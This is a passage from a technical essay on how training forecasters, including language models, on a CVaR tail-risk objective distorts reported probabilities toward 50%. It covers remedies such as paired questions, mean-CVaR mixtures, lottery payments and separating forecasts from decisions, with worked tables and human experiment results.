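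| Calibration error, people with the disease | 21.08% | 7.53% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.90 | 0.95 |

CVaR training improved all three measures, although the theory for both single-event and pooled tails predicts less honest reports.

### Why calibration could improve

The largest improvement was in the extra sample, which the researchers had selected by outcome. Everyone in it had the disease, so a model that always forecast 100% would have had no calibration error there. A model that forecasts the true probabilities does badly on sick people whose features look healthy. Training on a pooled tail raises the lowest forecasts, which reduces the error in this group even when it makes the forecasts less accurate overall.

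The models were also too simple for the data. The researchers drew the features of sick people from a wide distribution centred on 0 and those of healthy people from a narrow one centred on 1. Given only one feature, the chance of disease is nearly 100% when that feature is 0, 3% at 1, 50% at 2 and 99% at 3. A logistic regression can't fit a risk that falls and then rises, because its log odds are linear in each feature. It therefore can't produce the true probabilities under either objective.

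A small example shows how CVaR can help such a model. Suppose 80% of patients have a 10% risk and the other 20% have a 90% risk. A flexible model can give each group any probability, while a limited model must give the rare group exactly twice the probability of the common group. Direct calculation with the Brier score gives these reports:

| Model | Objective | Common group (true risk 10%) | Rare group (true risk 90%) | Overall calibration error |
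|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | Average | 10% | 90% | 0 |
| Flexible | CVaR, α = 0.3 | 33% | 67% | 23 points |
| Limited | Average | 27.5% | 55% | 21 points |
| Limited | CVaR, α = 0.3 | 33% | 67% | 23 points |

Both models give the same reports when trained on CVaR, with an error of 23 points in the rare group. CVaR therefore raises the flexible model's error in that group from zero and lowers the limited model's from 35 points.

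In this example the overall error still gets slightly worse, whereas in the simulation it improved. This is possible because neither model was minimising calibration error. Ignoring any regularisation, ordinary logistic regression already reaches the lowest average log loss on its training data possible for a model of this form, so CVaR can't have lowered it further. But calibration error and ranking quality can improve while the average log loss gets worse.

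The overall improvement of 2.8 points is also small for 1,000 test cases. With forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a calibration error of about 3 points by chance. The error would be smaller if most of its forecasts were close to zero.

### A direct test

The loss in logistic regression is the negative log score, so Verma and colleagues trained a model on the CVaR of a scoring rule. But they used only one tail level, a pooled tail and a model that couldn't output the true probabilities. None of the experiments described here varies α and compares the resulting reports with the predicted map.

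A simple test would use urns with known shares of red balls. The model sees which urn a ball comes from and reports the chance of red, and the developer trains it on the CVaR of the Brier score, with a separate tail for each urn. The predictions are:

| Share of red | α = 1 | α = 0.8 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
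| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.875 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

The runs at α = 1 show whether the model has learned each urn's share of red balls. If it reports 0.7 for the urn with 80% red balls even at α = 1, the shading has some other cause, as it may have had in the human experiments. Batches of perhaps 1,000 draws per urn would avoid the bias towards honest reports that small batches introduce.

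Another set of runs could rank the scores from all urns together. If the urns' shares of red balls are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and α = 0.8, the predicted reports with a pooled tail are 0.6 for the urn with 60% red balls and 0.8 for the one with 95%. With a separate tail for each urn, they are 0.5 and 0.94. The results would therefore also show which kind of tail the training code actually uses.

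Since the shares are known, the researcher can compare each report directly with the true share and with the prediction. Calibration error would be a poor way to judge the outcome. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, call a calibration measure truthful if stating the true probabilities gives the best expected result. The usual binned error is not truthful on a finite sample. For 1,000 draws with evenly spread probabilities, honest reports would have an error of about 3 points by chance, while a constant report of 50% would have an error of about 1 point.

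The first learner should be a table with one adjustable number per urn, which can represent every map from urns to reports exactly. The second could be a language model that writes its reports as text, with some runs starting from honest reports and others from 50% for every urn. The starting point doesn't change the incentive, so if the table reaches the predicted reports but the language model stays near its starting reports, the training method has failed to find the best report.

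## What restores honest reports

A developer whose forecaster answers 50% to most questions might try to design a better score. At small tail levels, no score can solve the problem. Suppose both outcomes have probability at least α. Whichever outcome pays less then fills the whole tail, so

CVaR = the lower of S(r, 1) and S(r, 0)

Because the belief p no longer appears, forecasters with any beliefs between α and 1 − α rank all possible reports in the same order, whatever the payment formula. At α = 0.2 this includes beliefs of 0.3 and 0.7, so the payment can't give a forecaster a reason to reveal which outcome it thinks is more likely. A flat fee would pay the same for every report, so it would neither penalize nor reward honesty.

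This range has length 1 − 2α, while the flat interval of a proper score has length 1 − α. A designer can therefore recover some beliefs that cannot be recovered from a single report.

### Asking twice

One way is to ask the same question twice with opposite constants. Adding 1 to the Brier score when the event happens gives every belief above 1 − α its own report, and subtracting 1 does the same for every belief below α. At α = 0.3, the two reports are:

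| Belief | Report with +1 | Report with −1 | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.9 |

Under the plain Brier score, the forecaster with belief 0.8 would report 0.5 at this tail level, and the reader could infer only that the belief lies between 0.15 and 0.85. When α is at least 0.5, the two reports together identify every belief. At α = 0.05 they help very little, because they don't distinguish between beliefs from 0.05 to 0.95.

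The developer also needs to take the CVaR of each question's reward separately. If the developer adds the two rewards and takes the CVaR of the total, the constants cancel, and the forecaster gives the plain Brier report to both questions.

### When the designer knows the preferences

For a forecaster with a smooth utility function, a designer who knows the function can do much better. Liu and Saona describe every payment rule that is proper for exponential utility with a known risk aversion θ. One example is

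payment = −ln[1 + (y − r)²] / θ

The utility of this payment is −1 − (y − r)², which is the Brier score minus a constant. A forecaster that maximises its expected utility therefore reports its belief.

A designer who doesn't know θ loses almost all of this precision. Liu and Saona prove that a fixed rule under which honesty is optimal at every θ has only two possible forms, apart from some freedom in the payments for reports of exactly 0 or 1. Either the payments don't depend on the report, or the rule pays more when the outcome reported as likelier happens and less when it doesn't. The second form reveals only which outcome the forecaster thinks is likelier.

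Liu and Saona begin their proof, like the argument about CVaR, with the observation that as θ grows, the forecaster comes to value a report by the lower of its two payments. All reports strictly between 0 and 1 must then have the same lower payment, since otherwise a very risk-averse forecaster would choose a report with a higher minimum payment over the honest one. From this, they show that the rule can offer at most two different pairs of payments.

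Schlag and van der Weele (2013), in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*, prove the related result that no payment fixed by the report and the outcome elicits a probability from forecasters with every kind of utility function. They explain that the designer can vary the payment only with the outcome, while both the belief and the utility function are unknown. Under CVaR, even a designer who knows α exactly can't separate beliefs between α and 1 − α, because the forecaster's objective is the same for all of them. Liu and Saona's rule also fails there. At α = 0.2, a forecaster with belief 0.7 has only the lower payment in its tail whichever outcome it names, so it has no reason to name the likelier one.

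*Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* considers forecasters that also weight outcomes by rank. Building the utility function into the payment removes the distortion from utility but not the one from weighting, so the forecaster reports its decision weights. With a standard weighting function, a belief of 0.8 becomes a report of 0.61 when all the payments are gains and 0.74 when they are all losses. A reader who knows the weighting function can invert it to recover 0.8 from either report.

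Knowing CVaR's weighting function doesn't help in the same way, because it isn't strictly increasing.

### Mixing in the mean

A developer can also change the objective instead of the score. Suppose the forecaster maximises

λ × (average score) + (1 − λ) × CVaR

with α close to zero. For a belief p above one half and a report above one half, the second term is the score for "no". The objective is then the average score of a forecaster with belief λp, so the best report is the larger of 1/2 and λp. For the running example with λ = 0.8, this gives 0.64. Other values are:

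| Weight λ on the mean | Belief 0.6 | Belief 0.8 | Belief 0.95 | Flat interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 | none |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.17 to 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | everything short of certainty |

The flat interval runs from 1 − 1/(2λ) to 1/(2λ), so it shrinks as λ rises but disappears only at λ = 1. An objective that weights the mean and the worst case equally leads to the same report of 0.5 as the worst case alone. High reports are also capped. At λ = 0.8, a forecaster that is 99% sure reports 79%.

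The mixture is much more useful when combined with a constant. A constant alone only moved the flat interval, but once the mean has some weight, adding 1 to the Brier score when the event happens removes the interval. This works because "no" is then the worse outcome at every report above zero, and the belief still affects the best report through the mean. The best report is λp for every belief p short of certainty, so a reader can recover the belief by dividing the report by λ.

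In principle this works for any λ above zero, but the incentive weakens quickly as λ falls. A forecaster that reports as if its belief were higher by d loses λ²d². At λ = 0.8 this is 64% of the loss under the ordinary average, and at λ = 0.1 it is 1%. Noise in the training samples might hide so small a difference.

### Paying with a lottery

The impossibility argument applies only to payments fixed by the report and the outcome, so it doesn't rule out payments that also depend on a random draw. Schlag and van der Weele trace the idea of paying in lottery tickets to a 1961 paper by Cedric Smith. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance*, give a simple version for probabilities, in which the forecaster can win one of two fixed prizes and a better Brier score raises its chance of winning the larger one. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, give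 a general version that also works for other quantities, such as means. Sandroni and Shmaya also credit Lambert (2011), who characterised the mechanisms that elicit honest reports when the designer doesn't know the forecaster's risk preferences.

To adapt the method to CVaR, let the forecaster start with a prize worth 1 and lose it with probability ε(y − r)². Under belief p, the total chance of loss is

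ℓ = ε[p(1 − p) + (p − r)²]

There are now only two possible rewards, 0 and 1. If ℓ is below α, losses fill a share ℓ/α of the tail and the kept prize fills the rest. If ℓ is α or more, losses fill the whole tail. Hence

CVaR = max(0, 1 − ℓ/α)

The chance of loss is lowest at r = p, so the honest report is the only best one whenever εp(1 − p) is below α. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, this holds for every belief p if ε is below 4α.

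For the forecaster with belief 0.8 at α = 0.1:

| ε | Chance of loss if honest | CVaR of the honest report | CVaR of reporting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.048 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.160 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, losses fill the tail whatever the forecaster reports, so it has no reason to prefer one report to another. Anyone who copies the published methods unchanged runs this risk. Sandroni and Shmaya's example corresponds to ε = 0.5, which at α = 0.1 gives no incentive to report honestly when the forecaster's belief is between about 0.28 and 0.72. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2010), an earlier version of Hossain and Okui's paper, describes an experiment that corresponds to ε = 1, which at the same tail level fails for beliefs between about 0.11 and 0.89.

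The published guarantees assume that the forecaster always prefers a higher chance of the larger prize. CVaR meets this condition only while the chance of loss is below α. Hossain and Okui's method can keep it there. The forecaster wins when its squared error is below a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and an upper limit, so raising the limit lowers the chance of loss. At α = 0.05, a limit above 5 is enough.

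The lottery also works when the tail covers a pool of questions. The condition then applies to the average chance of loss, so for evenly spread beliefs any ε below 6α works. The reward R of Damani and colleagues adds a Brier term to correctness, and the lottery can use it by having the model lose the prize with probability ε(1 − R). If the model reports its confidence p honestly, its chance of loss is ε(1 − p²). When ε is below α (and at most one half, so that the probability never exceeds 1), the model has an incentive to state its true confidence and an incentive to choose the answer most likely to be right, both of which may be missing under CVaR of the original reward.

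Paying by lottery can also give a forecaster a reason to gather information. Liu and Saona describe an analyst who thinks a project has a 50% chance of success and can pay for an assessment that will move this to 75% or 25%. At α = 0.1, the plain Brier score leads the analyst to report 50% after either result, so the assessment is worth nothing to them. With the lottery at ε = 0.3, the assessment raises the analyst's CVaR from 0.25 to 0.44, if CVaR is calculated over the assessment's result as well as the project's outcome and the lottery draw.

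### What the lottery costs

Losses have to be rare for the method to work, which makes learning slow. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.19, just below the limit of 4α, an honest forecaster loses the prize about 3% of the time on events with probability 0.8, and one that reports 0.5 loses it about 5% of the time. A developer would need about 1,000 questions for each report to separate the two by two standard errors. With the average Brier score, about 30 would be enough.

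Training can also stall. In a batch of 100 such questions, the tail holds five rewards. An honest model loses five or more prizes in about 19% of batches, and all the rewards in the tail are then zero. In those batches, the usual CVaR estimator for a model that writes its reports as text produces no update. Lowering ε makes such batches less common, but it also makes losses even rarer.

Replacing the draw with its expected value would remove the incentive to report honestly, although it is a sensible way to reduce noise under the ordinary average. The reward would become 1 − ε(y − r)², a rescaled Brier score, so the forecaster with belief 0.8 would again report 0.5 at any α up to 0.4.

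The larger objection is that the lottery works by turning CVaR back into an average. As long as ℓ stays below α,

CVaR = 1 − (ε/α) × (average Brier loss)

so the forecaster maximises its average Brier score, with extra noise. A developer who is free to choose the objective could train on that average directly. The lottery makes sense only when someone else has fixed the tail objective, for example because the forecaster is a person, or a model whose training code the developer can't change.

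### How people respond to lottery payments

Experiments with people have had mixed results. Hossain and Okui had 153 students in Japan state the chance of drawing a certain colour from an urn whose contents they knew. Each student did this once for a lottery payment and once under the quadratic rule, and their reports were closer to the true probabilities under the lottery. Schlag and van der Weele mention similar support from Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout. But as Hossain and Okui acknowledge, Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1999) found that paying people in lottery tickets didn't make them risk neutral, and that money worked better.

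The most detailed evidence against the method comes from Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. Their participants knew the chance that a computer had selected a red urn instead of a blue one, and could win $8 by reporting it. With a known chance of 80%, three of the possible reports gave these chances of winning:

| Report | If the urn is red | If the urn is blue | Overall |
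|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

All participants read that honest reports maximised their chance of winning. Among those who also saw the figures for each report, 53% of reports were false when the known chance was 20%, 30%, 70% or 80%, compared with 20% among those who didn't. The false reports leaned towards 50% only in the group that saw the figures, so the incentives seem to have caused the shading.

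Part of the problem was that participants had to combine the two chances into one. When Danz and colleagues supplied a calculator that did this, false reports fell to 40% of the total and no longer leaned towards 50%. Several participants explained that a report of 50% guaranteed a 75% chance whichever urn the computer had selected. They were treating the chances of winning as the payoffs and protecting the lower one, much as a CVaR forecaster would if the developer replaced the draw with its expected value. Participants' risk attitudes, measured separately, didn't predict who misreported.

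Danz and colleagues also asked 162 people to choose among 11 pairs of winning chances, with no forecasting task. Participants knew that the first chance in the pair would count with probability 20% or 30%. Most didn't choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When that probability was 20%, 51% chose a pair that corresponds to a report closer to the centre, and 20% chose a more extreme one. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs discourage honest reports in practice.

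Much of this shouldn't carry over to a trained model. Training adjusts a model according to the prizes it wins, so the model doesn't need to understand the payment rule or combine probabilities. The incentive would still be weak, though. Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowered participants' chance of winning by one percentage point. With ε = 0.19, it would lower a model's chance by about 0.2 points.

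### Separating the forecast from the decision

The simplest fix is to train the forecaster on its average score and apply CVaR only to the decisions that use the forecast. Decision-makers can still be as cautious as they need to be, because someone who knows p can work out the CVaR of each available action at any tail level, whereas someone who receives a report of 0.5 often can't.

It also puts the caution in the right place, because people disagree about which outcome is bad. Suppose the forecaster believes that tomorrow has an 80% chance of being dry. The organiser of an outdoor event can rent a tent for 10, and rain without a tent would cost 30. A farmer can irrigate for 10, and a dry day without irrigation would cost 15. At α = 0.5, a forecaster trained on CVaR reports a 60% chance of dry weather. The costs of doing nothing are then:

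| Forecast | Decision rule | Organiser, without a tent | Farmer, without irrigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 80% dry | Average cost | 6 | 12 |
| Honest, 80% dry | CVaR at α = 0.5 | 12 | 15 |
| CVaR-trained, 60% dry | Average cost | 12 | 9 |

Each of them should pay for protection when doing nothing costs more than 10. With the honest forecast and a CVaR decision rule, both do. The forecast distorted by cautious training leads the organiser to the same choice, because the organiser happens to fear rain, the less likely outcome. But it leads the farmer to skip irrigation, even though irrigation is worthwhile under the honest forecast on average cost alone.

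A decision-maker who applies CVaR to an already distorted forecast counts the caution twice. If rain without a tent cost 20 instead of 30, the organiser's CVaR would be 8 under the honest forecast, too low to justify renting the tent, but 16 under the distorted forecast.

Applying CVaR to the decision already allows for the forecaster being wrong, so the forecast doesn't need to be cautious for that reason. By the reweighting formula, the organiser's figure of 12 is the highest average cost for any chance of rain up to 40%. The organiser is therefore protected even if rain is twice as likely as forecast, and the farmer has the matching protection against dry weather.

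The separation works only if the forecaster's reward excludes the results of the decision. A model that shared the organiser's costs would have an incentive to report whatever led the organiser to rent the tent. Hossain and Okui warn of a similar problem with lottery payments, which fail when the designer can't observe the forecaster's personal stake in the event.

A language model that gives medical answers and states its confidence in them needs both kinds of objective in the same training run. The developer can compute them separately and then add them:

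CVaR of the harm reward + average of (correctness − Brier penalty)

The first part makes the model avoid rare, very harmful answers. The second makes honest confidence its best report, as long as the harm grader doesn't see the stated confidence. Adding all the rewards before taking the tail would distort the reported confidence again. Correctness has to stay in the average with the Brier penalty so that the model gains nothing from giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.
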